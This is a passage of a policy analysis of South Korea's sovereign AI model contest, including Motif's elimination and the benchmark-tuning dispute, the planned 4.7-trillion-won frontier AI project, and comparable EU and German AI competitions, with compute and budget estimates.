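Ryu said that the citizens had not changed the result, and the arithmetic supports him on this point. The average citizens' score was 7.03 out of 10 and the highest was LG's 7.6, so Motif's can't have been much below 5.3. Without the citizens' points, Motif has at most about 60.5, against 61.4 for LG. Any explanation of Motif's low user score must therefore include the professionals' 15 points.

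His claim that the user scores varied no more than the other measures was less convincing. The user scores had a gap of 5.0 points out of 25, the largest of the three measures both in points and as a share of the maximum.

Both panels could see the company names while scoring. Nobody has measured the effect of name recognition, but to have changed the outcome, it would have to account for at least two-thirds of the 4.8-point difference between LG and Motif. That is possible, but it would be a large effect. Upstage is also a start-up and scored 18.1, although its link with the internet portal Daum probably makes it better known than Motif.

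The ministry could measure the effect of names on users' scores fairly cheaply in the third stage. Half of the panel, chosen at random, could see the names while the other half saw only letters. A large difference between the two halves' scores would show that names mattered. Users who worked out which model a letter stood for would at worst make the effect look smaller than it is.

Repeat membership was another weakness of the professional panel. The lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom told a parliamentary audit in October that about 67% of its members had also marked the first evaluation, according to *독파모 평가위원 중복 논란 재점화…국감서 심사 공정성 도마* (김, 2026). Most of them had therefore tried earlier models from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, but were evaluating Motif's for the first time. This familiarity could have helped or hurt the three companies, since panelists may prefer what they know or get bored with it.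 Appointing new members would have avoided that uncertainty.

Users also judge more than the model. Park Seung-hee, an executive at the software company Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that usability depends on the interface and outside tools, and wanted the ministry to record exactly which version and system the panel had tried (서 reported the proposal in September). Kim Kyung-man of the ministry said officials had told the markers to focus on the prototype and the model itself and not to reward a polished interface. It is unclear how well 185 members of the public can follow that instruction.

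### Did Motif tune its model to the test?

Motif's index score drew suspicions of "benchmaxxing", or choosing training data and methods to raise a model's score on particular benchmarks, before the ministry had announced any result. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, had approached the Korean teams around the time of ICML, a machine-learning conference held in Korea in July 2026. 서 reports that the company offered to raise their scores on specific tests. AfterQuery later described itself on LinkedIn as the only data partner for Motif 3.

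The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, where a model learns a test so closely that its score no longer reflects its wider ability. The ministry accepted this finding and deducted no points.

That was the right decision on the evidence, but the check has limits. Artificial Analysis sees a model's answers, not its training data. It has a reasonable chance of catching a model that has memorised the questions, but less chance of catching one trained on thousands of similar questions. Such training isn't clearly wrong anyway, because the index includes coding and office tasks that customers would pay for, and training for them may improve the product as well as the score.

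Motif answered that it had worked with AfterQuery to improve the model as an agent, not only to raise its benchmark scores. 장 and colleagues report that an employee of a rival suggested Motif publish its scores from before and after the collaboration. Those scores would be useful evidence, though the rules didn't require them and no other team seems to have offered similar ones.

If Motif's index score overstated its model's ability, the model should have done badly on other tests. It did come last on the agency's test, but only 0.35 points below the average. The teams' scores on that test were so close that the result is weak evidence and can't settle the question. A set of new questions, written after the teams had submitted their models, would have been far more informative.

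### The objection and the ministry's reply

Motif at first accepted its elimination, but it filed an objection on 25 August and made it public two days later. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), the company demanded detailed scores, the formula for the benchmark points, the experts' criteria and reasons, and an answer on whether the users had scored blind. It also asked for a reassessment, but said it didn't want to overturn the result and would stay out of the third stage whatever the review decided.

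The ministry was more secretive in August than it had been in January. On 18 August it gave only averages and gaps, again partly to protect the loser. Two days later it named the leader in each part. By then, withholding the scores did little to protect the loser, because Han had published Motif's scores on the afternoon of the announcement. On the evening of 27 August the ministry released the scores for all four teams. *과기부, 독파모 2차 평가 점수 공개···SKT 70.6점 1위* (선, 2026) notes that the other teams had agreed to the release.

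Kim Kyung-man gave the ministry's fullest defence. He did not dispute the index and agreed that Motif had done well on it. But he argued that building a good model and putting it to use are different abilities, and that the project had set targets for services as well as performance from the beginning. 남 (2026) reports in *과기정통부, 독파모 평가 '공정성·기업 보호' 최우선…"투명한 절차로 이의신청 심의"* that he also pointed to the teams' consent and said the ministry had sent out the criteria on 17 June.

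The defence is weaker because formal notice came late, when the three surviving teams had about two weeks of development left and Motif had about six. The teams had discussed the criteria at several meetings and presumably knew roughly what was coming. The late notice was still bad for everyone, though Motif had, if anything, slightly more time to react.

Employees of competing teams told 장 and colleagues that Motif kept changing its complaint, first demanding the scores and then, once it had them, questioning the experts. One of them argued that the ministry couldn't name its judges, because judges can't serve again once their names are public and Korea has so few qualified people that officials had considered foreign professors. NIPA, which runs the contest, has 7,521 registered evaluators across all its programmes, 57% of whom had not judged anything in five years. It is unclear how many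 of the 7,521 could read a large model's training logs.

Another employee thought Motif had a point about the experts. The ministry had published the total marks they gave without explaining how it chose the experts or how they applied the criteria. The same person opposed cutting the weight of the benchmarks, since this would give more points to the least transparent part of the evaluation.

NIPA told Motif on 10 September that it had dismissed the objection. The document reportedly gave no reasons and did not rule on the points Motif had raised, and the ministry said it would explain its grounds to the company separately (김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). Motif had already received the scores, which were much of what it wanted. The dismissal may have been correct, because the ministry had applied the rules it sent out in June. But a private explanation will not help other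 teams decide whether to enter a future competition.

### What a valid test would measure

The contest originally aimed for models that reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. Testing for that requires comparing how well they and the leading foreign models do hard tasks, using several independent benchmarks and some questions that no team could have prepared for. An Gwang-seop of Sejong University said that a good model scores well whichever test it takes. That is a sensible standard, and it would also make tuning a model for a particular test less useful.

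By this standard, the August result looks wrong. LG's index score was about two-thirds of Motif's, and Motif ranked only tenth worldwide. The ministry kept a model very far from the target, at least on this index, and eliminated the closest one. The teams would also use the awarded chips for their next models, so the judges should care about what each team achieves with the resources it gets. Motif reached its score in about six months with 13 billion active parameters, compared with LG's 37 billion. Unless tuning explains most of Motif's lead, this result is good evidence that the team would have used another thousand GPUs well.

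The index is a much weaker guide if the aim is a model that many Koreans use. 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, a column by Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, defends the elimination on these grounds. It argues that a benchmark has no real users, so it can't show whether a service stays up when thousands of people log in, works with a company's databases or is affordable to run. Lee wants the ministry to measure response times, running costs and field-trial results instead of collecting impressions.

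The parliamentary research service has similarly recommended counting market share and actual use by citizens and companies. But 이 (2026) reports in *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까* that Korea has no good way to track how widely people use its domestic models, so the judges rely on opinion instead.

Market share would also be a biased measure. SK Telecom can offer a model to its telephone customers and Upstage can reach people through Daum, so both would score well even with a mediocre model. The ministry would get a better measure of the models themselves if it had the same group of companies and public offices try every model, then counted how many were still using each one two months later. This would take longer than the present schedule allows.

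The August evaluation tried to serve both aims by adding the marks together, which lets a model's popularity make up for weak performance. Minimum standards would prevent that. Lee Seung-hyun has suggested using the index either as a pass mark or with a weight of 20% to 30%. The actual weight of 25% was already within that range and produced a 4-point spread, so setting a weight does little to determine the index's effect unless the evaluation also specifies how to convert the index into marks.

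The ministry seems likely to keep the same broad structure for the third stage. On 26 November, NIPA officials said they had decided on the framework and direction, with a deeper expert review and a more neutral user test, but would not say whether users would score the models blind (이). The weights may also change. One finalist understood that the 40, 35 and 25 points were not fixed, and another wanted less weight on benchmarks.

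Park Yun-kyu, the head of NIPA, says he is looking for criteria that all the participating companies can accept. He has to satisfy the three companies that Motif beat on the index, and they have an obvious interest in making the index count for less.

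## South Korea's turn to one concentrated project

While the ministry and the teams argued over how to score the contest, officials were planning a second programme, the Korean frontier project. The contest divides its chips among several teams, but the project would supply a single developer or alliance with about ten times as many chips as one of those teams receives. The state would buy shares instead of giving the support away. The project's budget is about 4.7 trillion won, roughly 22 times that of the whole contest.

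### The case for pooling

Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung traces the plan to April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. The ministry then consulted companies and experts until mid-June on whether the contest was still on the right path. In an interview transcript by 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, Ryu says the companies and experts agreed that Mythos had changed the nature of the competition, and that the ministry concluded the contest was too small a response.

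Ryu said at a press conference on 2 October that teams with 1,000 GPUs each can't keep up with frontier models, according to the transcript by 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The ministry had asked whether giving every contestant more GPUs would close the gap, and the common answer was that Korea had to stop spreading out its resources. Nam quotes Ryu as saying that the contestants thought competing at the frontier would require something like the new project.

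The claim about scale holds up well. Under the earlier assumptions, a thousand B200s supply about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, against an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ for GPT-6 Astra. Ten thousand chips of the same speed would supply 1.4 × 10²⁶. The government wants Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which each peak at about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand of those would supply about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six months. Such a cluster would need some 22 months to match the Astra estimate, but only about ten weeks to reach 10²⁶, the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

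It is less clear that all the chips have to go to one developer. If the ministry split the 10,000 equally among the three remaining teams, each could still do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, around six times what it can do now. Giving them all to one team would triple that, which is worthwhile, and would save the state from paying for the same experiments three times. But the argument that 1,000 GPUs are too few mainly supports a bigger budget.

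The contestants' agreement is hard to weigh because it was reported by the ministry that supplies their chips. Also, the ministry's first idea was to give the work to two of them, and a company that expects to be chosen has little reason to object to pooling. An industry official who spoke to Nam in September wanted any frontier project to build on the contest, because the companies had already committed significant resources to it.

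### What the money would buy

The plan took shape over the summer. On 2 July the ministry played down a press report that the government would spend 5 trillion won of extra tax revenue from the chip industry and acquire 10,000 GPUs. It did agree that Korea needed to select and concentrate, according to 이데일리's *과기부 “5조원·GPU 1만개는 너무 앞선 얘기…프론티어 AI 위해 선택과 집중 필요”* (2026). On 20 July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, put the need at 3.5 trillion won, as 헤럴드경제 미주판's *배경훈 부총리, “프론티어 AI 추진, 3조5000억원 대규모 투자 필요”* (2026) reported. The cabinet approved a larger sum on 1 September. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, listed the main items:

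| Item | Budget | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3.85 trillion won | 10,000 chips of the Vera Rubin class |
| Data | 800 billion won | About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data |
| People | 25 billion won | A programme for generative AI talent |
| Total | 4.675 trillion won | |

(English-language reports round the first item to 3.9 trillion won. The wider budget line for top-tier models and technology is 5.6 trillion won, because it also includes other work.)

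The GPU item comes to 385 million won per chip, or about $285,000, which would rent a B200 for nearly five years at the contest's current rates. A newer chip costs more, and the sum presumably also pays for servers, networking and space to house them. *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증* (서 and 강, 2026) gives no breakdown, although this item takes up more than four-fifths of the money.

The chips also need a building with enough power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre in South Korea usually takes about 40 months to go from approval to running chips, so a start in 2027 depends on finding space in an existing data centre or renting chips in the meantime.

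The data item is also expensive, at 0.8 won per token, or nearly $600 per million tokens. It buys only about 2% of the 50 trillion tokens on which a contest team could train its model. The money must therefore be for unusually valuable material, perhaps written by experts or licensed from publishers, rather than for most of the pretraining text.

Only 0.5% of the total is for people, which looks low if Sam McCandlish of Anthropic is right that much recent progress came from better algorithms. But the chosen developer will presumably also use private money to pay its researchers.

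### Shares in place of grants

The government receives no shares for the chips and data it provides in the contest, but it would own part of whatever organisation trains the frontier project's model. Ryu's reason, according to Nam, is that the public should eventually share in the returns.

The money is to come from the new Future Response Fund, which is meant to smooth out swings in tax revenue and invest for the long term. One of its five accounts can support AI through grants, subsidies, loans or share purchases, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. The government is also introducing share purchases in its 2027 research budget, as a way to recover money and reinvest it, according to 정 (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*.

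Buying shares is slower than giving grants because the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to review the investment first, which Ryu expects to take considerable time. The shares will also have value only if the developer makes money, and that is harder for developers that give their models away, as most of the contest's teams do.

The recipient might be a special purpose company, a firm set up for a single project with its own shareholders and accounts. The state could then invest in the model without buying into the rest of SK Telecom or LG, and several developers could own shares in the company. In October Ryu said reporters had naturally inferred this arrangement from the choice of equity, but the ministry hadn't decided on it. The ministry also hadn't chosen the type of lead company, written the selection criteria, or seriously considered whether to allow foreign investors.

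Private investors are expected to add to the state's money, but it is unclear how much. Ryu spoke of about 5 trillion won from the government and a "corresponding" private investment, which seems to mean an equal amount. The figure given in parliament was 11 trillion won of private money, for a total of 16 trillion. If everyone paid the same price per share, the state would own about half of the company in the first case and about 30% in the second. Because this would make a large difference to the state's control, the ministry should settle the split before inviting bids.

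### A target near the best Chinese models

Ryu called matching American companies an unrealistic goal. With 5 trillion won of public money and matching private funds, he thought Korea could come close to the top Chinese open models. His assessment fits the budgets, since even 16 trillion won, about $12 billion, is roughly a quarter of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 alone. Ryu also told reporters that the ministry was working with experts on a concrete goal to replace the "vague" standard of 95% of a frontier model.

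Anyone can download the open Chinese models, so a project that only just met this target would give Korea a capability it could already have had for almost nothing. The added benefits would have to be a team that knows how to train such models, control over the next version, and some protection if Chinese developers stop publishing their weights. Ryu's description of the model as a security and strategic asset fits this reasoning. But a benchmark comparison with a Chinese model would not measure any of these benefits, so the new goal needs to cover more than performance.

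### What the minister told parliament

At a parliamentary audit on 23 October, Bae said that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier project to the two companies that win the contest's third stage (서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). The contest gives each company about 1,000 GPUs, while the new project would provide more than 10,000, and officials expected accusations that the state was concentrating resources on favoured companies. They therefore decided to choose the recipient through a separate open call and to have the state buy shares instead of making a grant.

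The open call addresses part of the worry, because Naver, Kakao, Motif and companies that never entered the contest can now apply, and Ryu promised start-ups a fair chance alongside the large firms. The switch to equity addresses less of it. The public gets shares in return for its money, but the recipient still gets the 10,000 GPUs, and investing in one company concentrates support more than the original plan for two.

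Park Jeong-ha, a member of the opposition People Power Party, was the project's main critic at the audits. He argued that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become an exclusive privilege for a particular group, and asked whether raising 11 trillion won privately would put pressure on businesses. In Seo's account of the hearing, Bae answers the first point with the two design changes, but the account includes no direct answer to the second. The worry about pressure is reasonable, because large Korean companies have many other dealings with the government and may find it hard to refuse an invitation to invest. Publishing a prospectus and letting each investor choose freely would help, but neither is possible until the ministry decides what it is selling.

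On 6 October Park also demanded papers showing who had decided to spend 4.6 trillion won, and where. Bae replied that he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the finance authorities and the president's office. He added that the project was still at the ideas stage and that officials had not written up the minutes of some meetings, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*.

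That defence was weak. The cabinet had approved the money five weeks earlier, so the decision about its size, at least, was well past the idea stage. It was also unusual to approve the money before deciding how to run the project. A week after the approval, when the National AI Strategy Committee, which advises on AI policy, held its anniversary event, 이데일리's *“5조 프론티어 AI, 독파모 다음은?”* (2026) reported that the government still hadn't decided this.

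Park raised the subject again on 23 October. He said the ministry had not handed over even the internal proposal document, and asked why it was withholding the draft budget it had sent to the finance authorities on 29 May. Bae said the ministry had submitted every official record, but some meetings had no minutes. The finance authorities opposed releasing the draft because parliament had never received one before, though Park's office could come and read it. Bae also denied that the president had ordered the project.

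The date of 29 May deserves more attention than it got because, by Ryu's account, the consultation with companies and experts ran until mid-June. If the May draft already contained the frontier project, the ministry asked for the money before it had finished asking whether to pool resources. This would not be improper, since budget deadlines are fixed and officials can revise a draft, but it would weaken the consultation as a justification for the design. Publishing the draft would show whether it included the project.

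### Running both programmes at once

Bae had publicly promised in late September that the contest would continue. On 2 October, Ryu said the ministry would definitely choose two finalists but was still considering whether to support them in the same way in 2027. That night the ministry clarified that the finalists would get the support originally planned and that the frontier project was a separate programme. It admitted that how it had explained the link between the two had caused confusion. On 5 October, Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*, still described the new competition as replacing an automatic extension for the finalists, while 정 (2026), in *독파모 계속 간다···정부, 4.7조 프론티어AI와 '투트랙'*, reported that their GPU support would continue.

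Lee Seong-yeob, the Korea University professor who had found Naver's exclusion predictable, would rather concentrate on the frontier project. If it succeeds, he expects companies and public bodies to use its model instead of the contest's, and he doubts the need to continue the contest "just to comply with the policy" (Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). In the same article, Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, wants the government to say first what the frontier model is for and how long it will take, because next year's frontier will be different from today's. He points out that the contest was itself meant to produce a frontier model. He also suggests upgrading the existing models and warns against paying twice for datasets and other resources.

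Bae argued on Facebook in September for keeping both, because industry doesn't always need an enormous model and cost, speed, security and specialisation matter too. This is true, but it justifies small models more than it justifies the contest's current ones, the largest of which has 750 billion parameters. Bae now measures the contest against open-weight models too, so the two targets have moved close together. Choi's complaint about unclear goals therefore seems right.

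Ending the contest would save little money, however. At the current rent, 1,000 GPUs for each of two finalists would cost about 160 billion won in 2027, or between 3% and 4% of the frontier budget. Continuing the contest would keep two experienced teams at work in case the larger project started late or failed. Duplication is a bigger problem for data, which both programmes could share, and for researchers, who can't work full-time on both.

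Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, criticized the government's reason for changing course. American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began, he wrote, and "what was lacking was our strategy". He has a point about the original target, which rose every time a better model came out. The ministry could hardly have predicted Mythos in particular, but it could have planned for frontier models to become much more expensive.

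The most practical objection is about timing. The ministry planned to open the frontier call in December 2026 and choose the recipient as early as February 2027, using the results of the contest's final evaluation. An AI industry figure who had been an expert judge in the contest told 이 that launching a new programme before the old one's evaluation ends was bound to confuse the participants.

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage have to finish their models by the end of January and would be preparing their bids at the same time, without knowing whether they are finalists. One will probably have its bid judged just after publicly losing the contest. They also don't know how much winning would help their bids. Ryu has said that the finalists deserve some consideration, perhaps an incentive or priority, because they relied on the original policy. But he also said that this must not distort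 the allocation or be unfair to a stronger outsider. Both principles are sound, and a small bonus could satisfy them if the ministry announced its size before the bids came in. Otherwise it would look like a favour to companies the ministry already knows.

### After the budget vote

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. According to 박 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, it includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data, people and related support to begin developing a top-tier Korean model, slightly less than the 4.7 trillion that officials had cited in October. The difference is almost certainly due to rounding, not a cut. The three items in the September bill add up to 4.675 trillion won, which becomes 4.7 if rounded and 4.6 if the remaining digits are dropped, and Park Jeong-ha was already using the lower figure on 6 October. The ministry's AI budget also stayed at 9.4 trillion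 won, while its total budget rose by about 80 billion.

The ministry now has the money, but the call does not appear to have opened in the first day after the vote. Reports of 3 December by 박 and by 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, mention neither an open call nor a decision on a special purpose company. In the last clear statement on the company, on 23 October, Bae said the ministry was still discussing whether to create one or invest in some other way.

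Smaller companies and universities have begun asking what will be left for them. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the software firm ThinkforBL, told 김 that the government must correct gaps in support caused by an unevenly distributed budget. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University wanted the government to publish its GPU allocation rules early and reserve some GPUs for start-ups, smaller firms and university laboratories. Reserving part of the frontier project's 10,000 chips would undermine the purpose of pooling them, so the reserved GPUs would probably have to come from the government's other machines.

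Large companies need more information too. In the mid-October opinion piece *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, 유 (2026) complained that businesses still couldn't tell what they would gain by taking part. The ministry had promised an outline of the application criteria that month.

Choosing a winner in February now looks ambitious. In 2025 the ministry took about six weeks from opening the contest to naming five teams, which only had to submit plans and give presentations. Bidders for the frontier project may have to form an alliance, agree on how to divide ownership and raise between 5 and 11 trillion won from private investors, and the Korea Development Bank must then complete its review. The ministry could meet its date by choosing a lead developer first and settling the investment afterwards, but the winner would then negotiate its terms without competition.

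## European contests with one winner or a few

European judges have mostly had to choose from written plans, whereas South Korea's judges could test finished models before dropping a team. The EU has held two competitions for time on its public supercomputers, which it buys jointly with participating countries through a body called EuroHPC. Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, is running a third contest, which pays in cash and drops teams along the way.

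| | Large AI Grand Challenge | Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Next Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | EU | EU | SPRIND |
| Opened | November 2023 | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| Recipients | 4, plus a late fifth | 1 | 10, then 6, then 3 |
| Main award | €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours each | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | Up to €26.5 million per team |
| Technical demand | At least 30 billion parameters | At least 400 billion parameters | A tenfold improvement in one measure |

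### Four small winners and a fifth

The European Commission accepted proposals for the Large AI Grand Challenge from 16 November 2023 to 13 February 2024, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge*. Only small and medium-sized companies could apply, each on its own. AI4Europe's *Large AI Grand Challenge* lists universities, research centres, large companies and consortia among the excluded. A company could propose one project for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and another for Leonardo in Italy, but could win only once.

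Each machine had two prizes, each worth €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours. The winners had 12 months to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters. Under the earlier assumptions, 2 million hours on A100-class chips supply about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model of the minimum size on 5 trillion tokens.

The Commission received 94 proposals and announced four winners in June 2024. Each winner received 2 million hours of computing time, which makes 8 million, the total that LUMI gives. EuroHPC then found another 800,000 hours for the fifth-ranked proposal on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. That brought the total for the five companies to 8.8 million. The Next Web's *EU awards €1M and 8 million supercomputing hours to 4 AI startups* (2024) counts the additional hours twice, because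 it credits the four winners with 8.8 million and then adds the fifth company's 800,000.

### What the winners delivered

Only Tilde has released a model of the required size that is clearly linked to its award.

| Company | Country | Field | Model linked to the award | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | Latvia | Translation and chatbots | TildeOpen LLM | Over 30 billion |
| Lingua Custodia, now Dragon LLM | France | Language AI for finance | First Dragon model | 3.6 billion |
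| Unbabel | Portugal | Translation | None clearly linked | |
| Textgain | Belgium | Analysis of hate speech | None clearly linked | |
| Multiverse Computing | Spain | Efficient language models | None clearly linked | |

Tilde got access to LUMI in September 2024, began training in March 2025 and released its model in September 2025. The release came 15 months after the prize but 12 months after access began, so whether Tilde met the deadline depends on which date it was counted from. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) acknowledges support from the challenge, LUMI and Latvia's share of the EU recovery fund, so the prize was not the project's only public support.

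Lingua Custodia changed its name to Dragon LLM and worked on a new architecture. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* reports that the first Dragon model has 3.6 billion parameters, 12% of the contest's minimum, and that larger versions will follow. It also says the architecture matches the quality of leading models with a third of the computing power. If that holds for larger models, the architecture could be worth more to Europe than another 30-billion-parameter model, though the contest asked for a model of at least that size.

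The other three are harder to trace. *Tower+* (2025), a paper on Unbabel's translation models, acknowledges two EuroHPC grants of computing time but does not mention the challenge. Textgain does not appear to have released a model of the required size. Multiverse Computing announced a 438-billion-parameter model called Quasar in September 2026, more than two years after its award. Its *Introducing Quasar 438B* does not connect the model with the contest or specify whether the company trained it from scratch.

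The rules made the results hard to check. Winners could either release their model under a non-commercial licence or just publish research findings, in which case outsiders would have no model to inspect. One released model and one promising architecture is a respectable return on €1 million in prizes by the standards of research funding. But the Commission could have learned much more from the contest by publishing a one-page account of what each winner trained.

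### One award for a frontier model

For its second competition, the Commission changed nearly everything. It launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 and closed it on 13 April, with a single award for a much larger model. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026), from the computing centre that hosts Leonardo, has the most detailed summary of the conditions:

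- The applicants had to be companies based in the EU and under EU control. They could bring academic partners, but a private company had to lead.
- They had to show a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters, and expertise in all the official EU languages.
- The new model needed at least 400 billion parameters and a modular design, such as a mixture of experts.
- It had to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the winner had to publish its weights and architecture.

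The winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing resources for a year, plus help from its AI Factories, which are support centres for companies that use the machines. The launch announcements mention no cash.

The organisers had planned to publish the result in May. On 19 June, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn, a Milan company that sells AI to banks, insurers and governments. Its partners include two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation.

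Outsiders know very little about why EUROPA won. Trabucchi reports in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that its proposal was the most convincing on strategic vision, ability to execute and potential impact. These criteria are sensible, but without public scores they could justify almost any choice. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) doesn't give the scores, the losing bidders or the number of applicants, although officials published applicant numbers in 2024. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many serious proposals EUROPA beat. The Commission also doesn't appear to have said whether Mistral, the French developer and the most obvious rival, applied.

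### What 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity can train

EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the award as a percentage rather than in GPU-hours, but the sizes of its machines allow a rough estimate. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 GPUs, Leonardo nearly 14,000, LUMI about 12,000 and MareNostrum 5 about 4,500. A 2.5% share of those four machines for a year is about 12 million GPU-hours, six times what each main winner received in 2024.

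Each chip in JUPITER and MareNostrum 5 peaks at nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and each chip in Leonardo and LUMI at somewhat over a third of that. The four machines together peak at about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. With 2.5% of that capacity for a year, at the usual 40% utilisation, EUROPA would get about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

South Korea gives each of its teams about as much in six months. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 80 times higher, so Europe's "frontier" award is small by frontier standards. The European figure could rise as EuroHPC adds machines. It could also be about half as large if "capacity" means only the machine time EuroHPC controls, because the host countries keep the rest. EUROPA may also get less, because the award is "up to" 2.5%.

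Renting this much computation would cost $20 million to $26 million at the commercial prices used earlier. That is a modest sum for a project that, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), should outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

### Domyn's own cluster

Two months after winning, Domyn raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it as debt. The money is for Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy with 5,760 Nvidia chips in 80 cabinets of 72 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*).

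Domyn rates Colosseum at 115 exaflops (115 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), which matches Nvidia's advertised best case for 4-bit arithmetic. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 5,760 chips as fast as the B200 would peak at about 13 exaflops. That is about 14 times the speed of the EuroHPC award, so Colosseum could do the award's full year of computation in less than four weeks.

One possible reason Domyn needs the public award is that Colosseum may not be fully available. Trabucchi said in June that it was still under development, and Domyn (2026) says it is building the machine with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. (The EU-control rule covers the applicants, and the published summary does not extend it to their partners on other projects.) Lenders also expect repayment, which gives Domyn a reason to use Colosseum for paying customers. Public machines let it train an open model without giving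 up that income.

The arrangement could be a bargain for the EU if Domyn also trains EUROPA's model on Colosseum. Using the whole machine for a year would supply about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. If Domyn relies on the public award alone, it is very unlikely to produce a model that outperforms the world's best. The Commission should ask Domyn how much of its own computing power it will commit, and publish the answer.

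The award covers only the compute needed to build a model. In Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), chief executive Uljan Sharka says that serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes much more compute than building it, and proposes spreading the compute for serving across all 27 EU countries.

### Progress since June

*Europa chce własnego ChataGPT. Jedna kluczowa różnica* (Spider's Web, 2026), an article on a Polish technology site, reported in June that Domyn had promised to train the model from scratch and release it within a year. By late October, the plan was for a model with about 500 billion parameters, to be released in 2027 (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*).

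Domyn also released a small model, Domyn Edge, on 20 October. It has 4 billion parameters, and Domyn trained it on 13 trillion tokens on Leonardo. That takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a fortieth of the EuroHPC award. The release shows that Domyn can complete a training run on one of EuroHPC's machines, but training a 500-billion-parameter model requires far more chips, which makes failures and delays in moving data much harder to manage.

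Domyn's ability to compete with the best is uncertain. Stanciuc notes that the company compared its larger existing model with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and that nobody has independently reproduced the results. Trade reports put Domyn's recurring revenue in the tens of millions, while it wants €1 billion of revenue within three years. Sharka told 葉's sources that the two main obstacles are raising more investment and persuading European companies to use European systems. A free model may help persuade them, but only if it is good enough to replace the American and Chinese models they already use.

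European developers have meanwhile produced large models outside the contest. Multiverse produced Quasar, and Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, reports that Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, twice EUROPA's planned total, and that Mistral intended to publish the weights three weeks later. Models with more than 400 billion parameters were rare in Europe when the Commission wrote its rules, but they will no longer be rare when EUROPA arrives.

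### Is a minimum size a good requirement?

Once a model's weights are public, anyone can check that it meets a minimum number of parameters, and this requirement stops a winner from spending a large award on a tiny model. Larger models can also store more facts and vocabulary, which should help them handle 24 languages.

Total parameter count is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. The compute needed to train a mixture-of-experts model depends mainly on its active parameters. If all of EUROPA's 500 billion parameters were active, the award would be enough to train it on only about 4 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active, as in LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, it would be enough for more than 50 trillion. The Commission was therefore right to suggest a mixture-of-experts design, but this design also makes the minimum parameter count easy to meet, because a team can add experts without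 using more of them for each token. The extra experts take up memory but add little computation.

The results of South Korea's second round suggest that a model's size is a poor stand-in for its ability. Only LG's and SK Telecom's models were big enough to meet the EU's minimum, and they had the two lowest scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The rule would have excluded the two highest-scoring models, from Upstage and Motif. However, four models are a small sample, and some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the test.

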